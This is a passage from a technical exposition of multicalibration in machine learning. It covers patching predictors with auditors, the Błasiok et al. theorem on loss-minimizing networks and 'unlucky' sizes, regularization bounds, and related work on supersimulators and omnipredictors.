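At s = 4β the right-hand side equals −4β² + 2β² = −2β², so adding 4βc to the logit lowers the log loss by at least 2β² nats. No clipping is necessary because every logit corresponds to a valid probability. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this result for every proper loss that satisfies a mild smoothness condition.

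For a group of probability p with average error δ, the best step in this bound gives a fall of at least 2pδ². In the group with prediction 0.7 and true rate 0.6, the two losses fall as follows:

| New prediction for the group | Fall in squared loss | Fall in log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.00019 | 0.00045 |
| 0.65 | 0.00075 | 0.00172 |
| 0.60 | 0.00100 | 0.00226 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.00024 |

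For this group, 2pδ² is 0.002, slightly less than the 0.00226 gain from the full correction. A correction twice as large as the error leaves squared loss unchanged and barely reduces log loss.

### Find an auditor, patch, repeat

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues obtained multicalibrated predictors by repeating this kind of correction. Their algorithm is a form of *boosting*, a method that builds a good predictor out of many small improvements. In terms of auditors it runs as follows:

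1. Start with any predictor, such as the constant 0.5 or a trained network.
2. Search the class for an auditor whose detected error exceeds γ in absolute value.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise patch the predictor and go back to step 2.

In their version, each correction applies to the members of a group who receive the same prediction v. If their outcome rate clearly differs from v, the algorithm shifts their predictions.

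When the procedure stops, the predictor is multicalibrated by definition. It must stop because each patch lowers the squared loss by more than γ², and the squared loss cannot go below zero. This holds even though groups overlap, so a correction for one group can worsen the predictions for another. A correction can also move people to a different predicted value and disrupt calibration there. Starting from the constant prediction 0.5, which has a squared loss of 0.25, the procedure makes fewer than 1/(4γ²) patches, or 2,500 for γ = 0.01. This limit does not depend on the number of auditors. A better starting predictor $f$ gives a lower limit, because the total decrease in loss cannot exceed the average of $(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$.

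As in the construction by Dwork and colleagues, each patch grows the program by about the size of one auditor, because the patched predictor evaluates the old one only once.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a circuit of size O(s/(α⁴μ)) is enough to satisfy the original definition, which limits the error within each group to α. Here s is the size of a circuit that decides membership in a group, and μ is the smallest group's share of the population. The formula pδ² explains this bound, up to constants. If the predictor rounds its outputs to about 1/α values, the cells that each contain less than a fraction α² of a group together hold at most a fraction α of it, which the definition allows us to ignore. Every other cell has probability at least α²μ, so correcting an error of α there lowers the loss by at least α²μ × α² = α⁴μ, and there can be at most 1/(α⁴μ) corrections. For α = 0.1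 and μ = 0.1, that limit is 100,000, so the paper's description of the finished predictor as "only slightly larger" than the auditors is accurate about growth rates but not about everyday numbers.

With real data, the algorithm has to estimate outcome rates from a sample, and each patch determines which rates it estimates next. The usual error bounds don't cover this, because they assume the rates were chosen before anyone looked at the data. Drawing a fresh sample for every round would solve the problem but require many more examples. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single example can affect the estimates. The number of examples needed then grows like log|C|/(α^5.5 μ^1.5), where |C| is the number of groups, compared with log|C|/(α⁶μ⁶) when drawing fresh samples.

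Finding an auditor can be harder than patching. Checking the groups one at a time takes time proportional to their number, which may be very large for a class such as "all small decision trees". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the search is about as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, where some function in the class correlates with noisy labels and the task is to find any function that correlates with them at least a little. This function need not belong to the class, because a patch works whenever there is a correlation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm for some classes is much faster than a search whose time grows as a power of |C|. A short program may therefore achieve a lower loss even though nobody has a practical way to find it.

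Multicalibration does not have to reduce accuracy. The algorithm can start from the best predictor in some comparison set and produce a multicalibrated one whose expected squared error is at most 6α higher. If the corrections change the predictions a lot, accuracy improves.

### Local loss optimality

Boosting proves that some larger class contains a multicalibrated predictor, but not that the loss minimizer in a given class is multicalibrated. As Błasiok and colleagues note in their paper on neural networks, a class might contain a multicalibrated predictor and another predictor that has a lower loss but is not multicalibrated. Minimizing loss over the class favors the one with the lower loss. Patching that predictor would lower its loss further, but the patched predictor might lie outside the class.

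The lemma also limits the errors that auditors can detect in a trained model. If no patch made from the auditors in a class lowers the model's log loss by more than ε, then every auditor in the class detects an error of at most √(ε/2), because a larger error would allow a larger fall. For ε = 0.0002 nats, the limit is 0.01. A predictor has *local loss optimality* for a set of changes if none of them noticeably improves its loss. This condition differs from the usual idea of a local minimum, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction that the model's parameters can move, because it compares the model with patched functions that the parameters may not be able to express.

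Calibration alone concerns auditors that see the prediction but not x. The corresponding changes to the predictor are *post-processings*, functions κ that replace each prediction v by κ(v) without using x. Błasiok and colleagues begin with the fact that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the outcome rate at prediction v is v, so predicting v already minimizes the expected loss there. If it is not calibrated, replacing each v by the outcome rate at v lowers the expected loss.

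This answers the question for decision trees, which sort inputs into leaves and give each leaf one probability. Post-processing a tree changes only the probabilities at its leaves, so the result is a tree of the same shape. A tree whose leaf values minimize a proper loss is therefore calibrated, even if it sorts the inputs poorly.

### Smooth calibration error

A neural network can't be expected to reproduce every possible post-processing, since some jump wildly between neighboring predictions. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual corrections. They use functions η that are *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that η(v) and η(v′) never differ by more than |v − v′|. The *post-processing gap* of f is the largest fall in squared loss that anyone can achieve by replacing f(x) with f(x) + η(f(x)), where η is 1-Lipschitz and the new values stay in [0, 1]. The *smooth calibration error* uses the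 same kind of function as an auditor:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}[\,\eta(f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,],$$

over all 1-Lipschitz η with values in [−1, 1]. Their main theorem bounds the gap on both sides:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

The lower bound follows from the lemma with c = η, because |β| ≤ 1 makes the patch βη a gradual correction too, so it counts towards the gap. The upper bound follows from expanding the square again, which shows that a correction η lowers the loss by 2E[η(y − f)] − E[η²]. The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, and subtracting the second can only reduce the gain.

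Neither constant can be improved. A single input with true probability 0.5 and prediction 0.5 + ε shows this for the lower bound, because the smooth calibration error is ε and the gap is ε².

A more unusual example illustrates the upper bound. Suppose two inputs are equally common, the first always has outcome 0 and the second always has outcome 1, and the model predicts 0.49 and 0.51. Because the predictions differ, an unrestricted post-processing could replace them with 0 and 1 and remove the whole squared loss of 0.2401. A gradual correction can only spread them to 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the loss by 0.0097. The smooth calibration error is 0.0049, whereas the expected calibration error is 0.49. The smooth calibration error can therefore be low even when post-processing could greatly reduce the loss, if that reduction requires treating nearly equal predictions very differently.

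Log loss needs more care. Suppose two equally common inputs have true probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and the model predicts ε and 1 − ε. Neither prediction is off by more than 0.1, and the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05 as ε shrinks. But the log loss grows without limit, so moving each prediction by less than 0.1 can yield an arbitrarily large gain. Błasiok and colleagues restore the two-sided relation by measuring everything on logits. They allow 1-Lipschitz corrections of the logit of at most 4 in either direction, and use auditors that change with the logit at a rate of at most 1/4. If smCE* is the largest error that these auditors detect, the possible fall in log loss satisfies

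$$2\,(\mathrm{smCE}^*)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}^* \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}^*.$$

The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than smCE*. So if no such correction lowers the log loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

The theorem has a counterpart for auditors that see x as well as the prediction. If every auditor in the class detects an error of at most γ, adding one of them, multiplied by at most 4, to the logit can't lower the log loss by more than 4γ. Together with the lemma, this makes the absence of easy improvements nearly equivalent to multicalibration, with a gap between γ and γ².

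Błasiok and colleagues offer only informal arguments that training reaches this state. A gradual post-processing needs at most a few extra layers, so the developers of a leading network would probably have added them if that lowered the test loss much. Gradient descent might also find such a simple change on its own. They call this last idea speculative, and they have no proof that gradient descent calibrates real networks.

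The theory fits the history of neural network calibration. Researchers found small networks well calibrated in 2005, larger image classifiers badly calibrated in 2017, and more recent networks well calibrated again. Błasiok and colleagues explain the 2017 result by the difference between training loss and test loss, the loss on new cases. Those classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss could hardly fall further, but post-processing could still lower their test loss. To be calibrated on new cases, a model must be locally optimal for test loss. With very large datasets the two losses are close, so a model that is locally optimal for training loss is nearly so for test loss.

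### Regularized training

There is a proven bound on smooth calibration error for *regularized* training, which minimizes the loss plus λ times some measure of the predictor's complexity. Suppose that post-processing always keeps a predictor in the class and raises its complexity by at most 1. If a gradual correction lowered the minimizer's squared loss by more than λ, the corrected predictor's loss plus penalty would be below the minimum, which is impossible. The post-processing gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Błasiok and colleagues proved this for the loss on the whole population, with an abstract measure of complexity.

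Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, extend the argument to a finite training set and a standard penalty, λ times the squared norm of the predictor. In a class where no norm exceeds 1, the penalty can never rise by more than λ. If training ends within err of the lowest possible total, the smooth calibration error on the training data satisfies

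$$\mathrm{smCE} \le \sqrt{\lambda + \mathrm{err}}.$$

For example, this is at most 0.02 when λ = 0.0003 and err = 0.0001. The bound for new cases adds a term for sampling noise and one for the class's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well members of the class can fit random labels.

The assumption about the class is strong, because the post-processed predictor must stay in the class and within its norm limit. Fujisawa and Futami test it on kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. It holds for the Laplace kernel, a similarity that decays exponentially with distance, when the input is a single number. That covers recalibration, where the only input is another model's score. But the assumption fails for the Laplace kernel with two or more input variables, and for the popular Gaussian kernel in any dimension.

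For such classes they prove a weaker bound, using the fact that these kernels can approximate any continuous function. Neither bound is tight enough to certify a model. For a kernel with values of at most 1 and a million examples, the smallest bounds that any choice of λ gives are about 0.35 when the assumption holds and 0.38 when it doesn't, at 95% confidence.

The experiments are more encouraging. On synthetic data with one input variable, the smooth calibration error was high for very small λ, where the model overfitted, then fell as λ increased and rose again once λ was too large. For kernel logistic regression, the error fell back towards zero at extremely large λ, because the penalty forced the model to output the overall outcome rate for every input, which is calibrated but uninformative.

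### A class that cannot absorb the patch

Logistic regression is the simplest class in which the argument fails. With one input variable, the logit must be linear, t = wx + b. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which half the cases have y = 0, with x spread evenly over [−3, 1], and the other half have y = 1, with x spread evenly over [−1, 3].

Below −1 only cases with y = 0 occur, so the true probability that y = 1 is 0. Above 1 only cases with y = 1 occur, so it is 1. Between −1 and 1 both kinds are equally common, so it is 0.5. Half of all cases fall in this middle range and a quarter fall on each side.

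By symmetry the best line has b = 0, and minimizing the log loss numerically gives w ≈ 1.45. The fitted model then compares with the truth as follows:

| x | True probability | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The prediction rises steadily with x, so each predicted value comes from exactly one x and errors cannot cancel. When the model predicts 0.79, the event happens half the time. The expected calibration error is about 0.12.

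The fitted model already has the lowest log loss in the class, 0.424 nats, so more data or longer training would not help. The class also contains a perfectly calibrated predictor, the constant 0.5, but its loss is higher, at 0.693 nats. The ground truth has a loss of 0.347 nats.

A gradual correction of the logit lowers the fitted model's loss from 0.424 to about 0.384 nats. The correction sets the logit to 0 wherever it lies between −1 and 1, and makes it grow twice as fast as before outside that range. But the corrected logit is flat in the middle and steep at the sides, and no straight line has that shape, so training within the class can't make the correction and the miscalibration remains.

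### Why linear models reach multiaccuracy but not multicalibration

Logistic regression does satisfy a weaker guarantee. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of features $\varphi_1(x), \varphi_2(x), \dots$, each scaled to lie in [−1, 1]. The slope of the expected log loss with respect to the weight on feature j is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\,\varphi_j(x)\,(y-f(x))\,].$$

At the minimum every slope is zero, so no feature correlates with the error. This is exactly multiaccuracy with the features as auditors.

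In the example with x between −3 and 3, the features are x (after scaling) and a constant. The predictions are too high by 0.17 on average for x between 0 and 1, and too low by 0.07 above 1. These errors cancel when weighted by x, because x is larger where the error is smaller. An auditor that marks predictions between 0.5 and 0.81 detects the first error, but this auditor is not a weighted sum of the features, so no slope condition rules out the error it detects.

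The predictor with outputs 0.7 and 0.3 shows how the same limitation affects groups. Let a be +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and let z be +1 for the members of each group who receive the prediction 0.7 and −1 for the rest. A logistic regression on a, z and a constant minimizes log loss by outputting 0.7 when z = +1 and 0.3 when z = −1, in both groups. This predictor meets all three slope conditions, and because log loss is convex in the weights, no other weights do better. So the log-loss minimizer in this class is calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated.

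The patch that would correct the error is proportional to the product a·z, because z has a weaker effect on the outcome in A than in B. No weighted sum of a, z and a constant equals that product. Adding the product as a fourth feature makes the minimizer equal to the ground truth and lowers the log loss from 0.611 to 0.587 nats. The difference, 0.024, is slightly more than the 2β² = 0.02 that the lemma guarantees.

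Adding features works here because there are only four kinds of input. In general, multicalibration involves conditions such as "x belongs to the group and f(x) = 0.7". Refitting the model changes f and therefore the conditions, so a fixed list of features isn't enough.

The result also applies to the last layer of a neural network, which for yes-or-no outcomes is a logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute. Błasiok and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Kim and others that retraining only this layer with log loss gives multiaccuracy for those features. Loss minimization alone gives multicalibration only if the class as a whole can absorb patches. Decision trees can do so by growing, and neural networks by adding nodes, although nobody has a provably efficient way to find the tree with the lowest squared loss.

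## Network size and multicalibration

If an auditor detects an error in the best neural network with n nodes, patching the network lowers its loss but also adds nodes. The original can therefore still be the best network of its size. Błasiok and colleagues address this in their paper on neural networks by considering how the lowest achievable loss changes with size. If the best n-node network has a detectable error, somewhat larger networks can achieve a noticeably lower loss. Since the loss can't fall below zero, this can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

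### The theorem

The networks consist of *ReLU* nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The nodes can be connected in any pattern without loops. A network's size is its number of nodes, which is usually far smaller than its number of weights.

Fix a population, an auditor size k and a number α > 0. Then for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, the following holds for every ε between 0 and 1. If the squared loss of an n-node network f is within ε of the lowest that n-node networks can reach, then

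$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,]\,\bigr| \le \sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$$

for every auditor c that a k-node network can compute from x and f(x). In other words, f is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε) for these auditors. The exceptional values of n are the *unlucky sizes*. The limit on their number is the same for every population, but the population determines which sizes they are.

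Researchers already knew that minimizing loss gives multicalibration when the class contains the ground truth. In that case a near-minimizer must be close to $f^*$, so no auditor can detect a large error in it. The new theorem doesn't assume that the class contains the ground truth. Suppose x determines the outcome, but no network with fewer than 10 million nodes predicts it better than a coin flip. The best network with 5 million nodes has a squared loss of 0.25, which it can reach by outputting 0.5 for every input, while the ground truth has a loss of 0. This prediction is off by 0.5 everywhere, but it passes every auditor with up to a million nodes.

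### The proof

Take an n-node network f and a k-node auditor c that detects an error β in it. The patched predictor is h(x) = clip(f(x) + βc(x, f(x))), and two ReLU nodes are enough for the clipping, since

$$\mathrm{clip}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)\bigr).$$

For example, z = 1.2 gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and z = −0.3 gives 0. The number β is a connection weight, so it adds no node. The patched network computes f(x) once and uses it both as an input to the auditor and in the sum. It therefore has n nodes for f, k for the auditor and 2 for the clipping, for a total of n + k + 2.

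Now write $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ for the lowest squared loss that n-node networks can reach or approach. It never rises with n, because a larger network can compute everything that a smaller one can, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Call n unlucky if k + 2 more nodes would lower it by more than α:

$$\mathrm{OPT}_n > \mathrm{OPT}_{n+k+2} + \alpha.$$

To count the unlucky sizes, we group them by their remainder when divided by k + 2. Two unlucky sizes with the same remainder are at least k + 2 apart, so the falls in loss that make them unlucky happen over separate ranges of n. Each fall exceeds α and they add up to at most 1, so there are at most 1/α unlucky sizes for each remainder. There are k + 2 possible remainders, which gives the limit of (k + 2)/α.

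At any other size, suppose the loss of f is within ε of $\mathrm{OPT}_n$. By the lemma on patches, h has a loss at least β² lower than f. But h has n + k + 2 nodes, so its loss is at least $\mathrm{OPT}_{n+k+2}$. Together these give

$$\beta^2 \le L(f) - L(h) \le \mathrm{OPT}_n + \varepsilon - \mathrm{OPT}_{n+k+2} \le \alpha + \varepsilon,$$

and this completes the proof.

Only the last of these inequalities assumes that n is not unlucky. So at every size, the error a k-node auditor can detect in a loss minimizer is at most the square root of the improvement that k + 2 more nodes would bring. The two groups with true rates of 0.8 and 0.2 illustrate this bound. The best squared loss is 0.25 for a class of only constant predictors and 0.16 for a slightly larger class that can separate the groups, an improvement of 0.09. The auditor that marks one group with 1 and the other with −1 detects an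 error of exactly 0.3, the square root of 0.09, in the constant prediction.

In the example with a threshold of 10 million nodes, the best loss falls from 0.25 to 0 in a single step. For auditors with a million nodes, the unlucky sizes are the 1,000,002 sizes just below the threshold. The best constant prediction still passes at those sizes, because a small network that outputs a constant is still far below the threshold after a patch. But the theorem covers every near-minimizer, and others might fail. A network with 9.5 million nodes might do most of the required computation and output 0.5 plus a tiny number that encodes its intermediate result. Its loss would be very close to 0.25, and an auditor that reads f(x) might be able to finish the computation.

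The limit is somewhat loose. A single node can output 0.5 for every input, so $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ is at most 0.25 for every n ≥ 1, and the number of unlucky sizes is at most about a quarter of (k + 2)/α. This bound is even lower when outcomes are partly random, because no network can then remove all of the loss.

### Closure under patching

The proof uses only the facts that larger classes of networks contain smaller ones and that patching a network increases its size by a fixed amount. Błasiok and colleagues therefore state a general version for any sequence of classes $F_0 \subseteq F_1 \subseteq F_2 \subseteq \dots$ in which patching a member of $F_n$ always gives a member of $F_{n+k}$. Such a sequence is *closed under patching* and has at most k/α unlucky sizes.

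Decision trees have this property when we measure their complexity by size. So do branching programs, which are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin. Linear models don't have it, as the logistic regression on a, z and a constant showed.

Whether larger networks can contain the patch depends on the network design. An auditor that takes f(x) as input can't finish before f does, so the natural way to patch a layered network adds layers as well as nodes. A series of models that grows only in width might not be closed under this kind of patching.

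### The constants for log loss

Log loss has no upper limit, so the counting argument needs a different starting point. A network that outputs a logit of 0 for every input gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its log loss is always ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The best log loss therefore starts no higher than 0.693 and can't fall below zero. The patched network needs only one extra node, which adds the correction to the logit, and no clipping.

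With these changes, Błasiok and colleagues obtain at most 0.693(k + 1)/α unlucky sizes. At every other size, a network within ε nats of the best log loss is multicalibrated with tolerance

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha+\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

The auditors in this version take x and the logit as input, instead of x and the probability. The factor of one half comes from the log-loss version of the lemma, in which an error of β means that log loss can be reduced by at least 2β² nats.

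### Networks of realistic size

The limit on unlucky sizes is large for auditors of any interest. With squared loss, k = 1,000,000 and α = 0.0001, exact minimizers have a tolerance of 0.01, but there may be about 10 billion unlucky sizes. The log-loss version allows about 3.5 billion for the same tolerance:

| Tolerance | Limit for auditors with 1,000 nodes | Limit for auditors with 1,000,000 nodes |
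|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,000 | 35 million |
| 0.01 | 3.5 million | 3.5 billion |
| 0.001 | 350 million | 350 billion |

If every node in a network receives input from all earlier nodes, n nodes have about n²/2 connections. A network with 400 billion weights, comparable to a large language model, would then have about 900,000 nodes. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 1,000-node auditors, at most about 4% of the sizes up to 900,000 are unlucky, so the theorem is informative. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit on the number of unlucky sizes exceeds 900,000, so every size up to 900,000 might be unlucky. The comparison with language models is rough because they are far more sparsely connected and use the same weights at every position in the text, so there is no single obvious way to count their nodes.

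Błasiok and colleagues suggest treating the choice of network size as partly random. If developers picked the size n uniformly from a range much wider than the number of unlucky sizes, they would probably avoid the unlucky ones. But for a million-node auditor, a tolerance of 0.01 and a 1% risk of picking an unlucky size, the range would have to include about 350 billion sizes.

The unlucky sizes can also form a single block. Suppose the best log loss falls smoothly with size, as the measured losses of language models roughly do, and equals a constant plus $0.5\,n^{-0.1}$. For million-node auditors and a tolerance of 0.01, a size is unlucky if a million more nodes would lower the loss by more than 0.0002 nats. The unlucky sizes are then all those below about 43 million nodes. That is far fewer than the 3.5 billion in the table, but a random choice among small sizes wouldn't help, because all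 of them are unlucky. Under this assumption, the best network passes once it is about 40 times as large as the auditors. Nobody knows the true curve for the best achievable loss, since we can measure only the losses that particular training runs reached.

For a small group, the stated tolerance is again looser than necessary. If the group has share p of the population and average error δ, correcting it has a guaranteed gain of 2pδ², which can't exceed α + ε at a size that isn't unlucky. With α = 0.0002 and an exact minimizer (ε = 0), the average error on a group that makes up 1% of the population is therefore at most 0.1. The tolerance of 0.01 alone would allow any error on that group.

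### A lower bound for juntas

Błasiok and colleagues could not determine whether networks have as many unlucky sizes as the theorem allows, but they use juntas, a simpler family, to show that the proof technique can't give a much better limit. An *n-junta* is a function of many yes-or-no inputs that depends on at most n of them. Juntas are closed under patching with auditors that take only x as input, because if f depends on n inputs and the auditor depends on k, the patched predictor depends on at most n + k. By the general theorem, minimizing loss over n-juntas gives multiaccuracy for k-junta auditors at all but k/α sizes.

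The lower bound comes from voting. Let x consist of m independent coin flips, each a vote of +1 or −1 with m odd, and let y be 1 if the majority is +1. A predictor that reads only m − k of the votes leaves k unread. Let the auditor output the majority of those k votes, with k also odd. The prediction is independent of the unread votes, so the average of c·f is zero. The outcome is not independent of them, because the unread votes count towards the full majority, and the average of c·y is more than

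$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}.$$

The auditor therefore detects an error of at least this size, whatever the predictor does with the votes it reads.

For k = 101 and α = 0.001, an electorate of m = 10,233 makes the detected error larger than √α ≈ 0.032 even for a predictor that reads 10,132 of the votes. Predictors that read fewer also fail, so there are 10,133 bad sizes, about a tenth of the limit of 101,000. Błasiok and colleagues prove that for every k and every α up to about 0.025, some population has at least k/(6π²α) bad sizes, or about k/(59α). No junta in the class is multiaccurate at these sizes, so a different training objective wouldn't help.

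The example doesn't carry over to neural networks. A ReLU network can compute the majority of any odd number of votes with two nodes, by adding up the votes and clipping (sum + 1)/2 to the range from 0 to 1. Each vote a junta depends on adds to its size, but a single node can take all the votes as input. A better limit may therefore exist for networks, but proving it would require a property of networks beyond closure under patching.

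### Penalizing size

A penalty on size removes the unlucky sizes altogether. Instead of fixing n, choose the size and the network together to minimize

$$L(f) + \frac{\alpha\,n}{k+2}.$$

Any choice whose squared loss plus penalty is within ε of the minimum is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε). Adding a patch raises the penalty by exactly α. If an auditor detected an error of size β with β² > α + ε, the patch would lower the squared loss by more than α + ε, and so lower the total by more than ε. This is impossible because the total is already within ε of the minimum.

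The chosen network also has at most (k + 2)/α nodes, because a larger one would incur a penalty above 1, while a network with no nodes, which outputs 0 for every input, has a total of at most 1. For k = 1,000,000 and α = 0.0001, the penalty is about one ten-billionth per node, so the network can have at most about 10 billion nodes. Błasiok and colleagues justify such a penalty by the cost of running a network, which grows with its size. A company that weighs this cost against accuracy is in effect minimizing a similar sum, but its penalty per node may be too high to give a useful tolerance.

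The same idea suggests checking a model by training a slightly larger one and seeing whether the loss falls. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses this comparison in a procedure for text models. The procedure picks a size at random, minimizes the loss at that size and at the next size up, and keeps the smaller model if the improvement is below a threshold. Otherwise it moves on to larger sizes. With probability at least 0.9, two models are enough.

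The guarantee assumes exact minimization at both sizes. In practice, a large improvement suggests that the smaller model is at an unlucky size or was not fully trained. A small improvement is weaker evidence, because training may have missed a much lower loss that the larger model could achieve. For a tolerance of 0.01, the threshold is also only 0.0002 nats, which could easily be less than the variation between two training runs.

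### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

In the regularity theorem of 2009, the predictor is larger than the tests it passes. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that every yes-or-no function g also has a predictor that passes tests much larger than itself, even though an auditor with more computing power than the predictor would seem able to compute something the predictor missed. For inputs of n bits and some size s, a circuit of size at most s generates outcomes that no distinguisher of size up to $s^{100}$ can tell from the real ones with an advantage above 1/10. The size s depends on g but is at most $n^{10^{300}}$.

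This is consistent with known lower bounds, in which the function is chosen after the predictor size is fixed. The 2009 paper by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan shows that for any predictor size, there is a function only somewhat harder to compute that no predictor of that size can even roughly approximate. A distinguisher that computes this function can then tell every such predictor apart from it. Dwork and Tankala instead start with a fixed function and look for a suitable size.

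The procedure for finding one starts with a simple circuit and tests it against every distinguisher up to the 100th power of the circuit's size. If a distinguisher has an advantage above δ, the procedure uses it to patch the circuit, then repeats the test with the larger circuit and a correspondingly larger set of distinguishers. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, the later paper that replaces *Supersimulators*, proves that this takes fewer than 2/δ² rounds. As in the boosting algorithm, each patch makes progress towards g, and the total progress has a fixed limit. The sizes grow so quickly because each round can raise them to about the 100th power.

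Dwork and Tankala point out the resemblance to the theorem on unlucky sizes. In both arguments, accuracy can improve by a large amount only a limited number of times as size increases, so at some size it barely improves, and a predictor of that size passes. The theorem's bound on the number of unlucky sizes can't guarantee a network smaller than its auditors, because the bound is more than k, so every size up to k could be unlucky. But the same proof gives a network about as large as its auditors if the steps in size get larger as the network grows.

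Starting at 1,000 nodes and doubling 34 times gives 35 network sizes, the largest about 17 trillion nodes. Doubling the size can lower the best log loss by more than 0.02 nats at most 34 times, because the total fall is at most 0.693 nats. So for at least one of the 35 sizes, n, doubling the network would lower the best loss by 0.02 nats or less. A network of size n plus a patch with an auditor of n − 1 nodes fits within 2n nodes, so the loss-minimizing network of size n passes all such auditors with errors of at most 0.1. Multiplying the size by 10 at each step instead would allow auditors nearly nine times as large as the network, but the sizes would soon become absurdly large.

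An auditor larger than the predictor can contain a copy of it and compute f(x) without being given it. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* notes that if a predictor passes such auditors, its rounded version is close to multicalibrated, even if the auditors receive only x. If the auditors are large enough to contain q copies, a predictor that passes them also passes tests that query it q times, as at the level of oracle access. The existence of supersimulators was already implicit in the 2020 theorem on code access by Dwork, Kim and colleagues. None of these arguments determines the right size for a given problem, which depends on a ground truth that nobody observes.

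### From loss minimizers to trained networks

The network theorem is about what networks can represent. Błasiok and colleagues state that it doesn't cover any training algorithm, including gradient descent, or the number of examples that training needs. It also doesn't show how to choose k. A larger k covers more groups but requires larger networks, and nobody knows how many nodes it takes to recognize, say, the patients with a certain medical history. Błasiok and colleagues describe their model, which assumes unlimited data and computation, as "highly unrealistic", and warn against concluding that optimizing a neural network automatically makes it fair.

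The standard solution to the problem of sample size is to use enough training examples relative to the number of weights. A network that minimizes the training loss then also nearly minimizes the true loss, and the theorem applies with a slightly larger ε. Błasiok and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because the known bounds require far more data than seems necessary in practice.

They put more weight on training that uses each example only once, where gradient descent works directly on the true loss. If such training runs long enough to approach the lowest loss possible for the network's architecture, the theorem implies that most of the resulting networks are multicalibrated. They present the claim that training gets this close as a heuristic belief, not a result.

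One-pass training may still end well above the minimum log loss for the network's size, and the excess counts as ε. If a model finishes 0.05 nats above that minimum, the tolerance is at least √(0.05/2) ≈ 0.16, however small α is. Part of the excess may be due to limited data, since a network that would improve with more text hasn't reached its minimum. Nobody can calculate the minimum for a large network, so ε can't be calculated either.

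The lemma behind the theorem is useful even without any of these assumptions. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers check groups for miscalibration, because any error they find can be used to escape a local minimum.

They also ask whether some class is both closed under patching and easy to optimize. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. Its method starts from an existing predictor and a list of groups, and fits a sum of small decision trees that corrects the predictions. Each tree splits on whether the prediction is above some value and whether x belongs to some group, so it can express conditions such as "in group A with prediction 0.7", which the linear models could not. Standard software fits these trees by minimizing squared loss.

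Because these corrections can create new errors at other predicted values, Jin and colleagues assume *loss saturation*, meaning that a second round of fitting would lower the loss by at most some small amount. The multicalibration error is then at most the square root of the sum of that amount and a term for rounding the predictions. The assumption serves the same purpose as the condition that n is not unlucky, but one can test it by running the second round. They report that it held on all their datasets. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, about 50 in their tasks based on census data, rather than everything that a k-node network can pick out.

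Gradient boosting fits a sequence of small models to the remaining errors. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a version that companies already run at web scale. After T rounds, the lowest multicalibration error reached on the training data is at most proportional to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces the bound to a tenth. Under further conditions on the small models, the paper also bounds the error on the whole population for log loss and derives how many rounds to run for a given number of examples. In its experiments on real data, running too many rounds hurt performance on new cases. These results supply the algorithm and the sample size that the network theorem lacks, but they don't extend to gradient descent on the weights of a neural network.

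## What multicalibration guarantees for other losses and other populations

A developer usually trains a model once, with log loss, and other people then use its probabilities for different purposes. A hospital may care more about missed cases than false alarms, and its patients may differ from those in the training data. With suitable auditors, multicalibration guarantees that decisions based on the predictions are nearly as good as those of any rule in a comparison class, for a wide range of loss functions. It also keeps predictions accurate on average when the mix of inputs changes.

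### From a probability to an action

Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from taking action t, a number, when the outcome is y. If the outcome has probability p, the best action is

$$k_\ell(p) = \arg\min_t\ \bigl[\,p\,\ell(1,t) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,t)\,\bigr].$$

For squared loss, the best action is p. For absolute error, |y − t|, the best action is 1 if p is at least one half and 0 otherwise. Finding the best action requires the loss function and p, but no data.

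Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, asked for a single predictor that works with this transformation for many losses at once. Fix a family of losses and a class C of rules, where a rule c takes the action c(x) on input x. The predictor f is an *omnipredictor* with error δ if every loss in the family satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(y, k_\ell(f(x)))\,] \;\le\; \min_{c \in C}\ \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(y, c(x))\,] + \delta.$$

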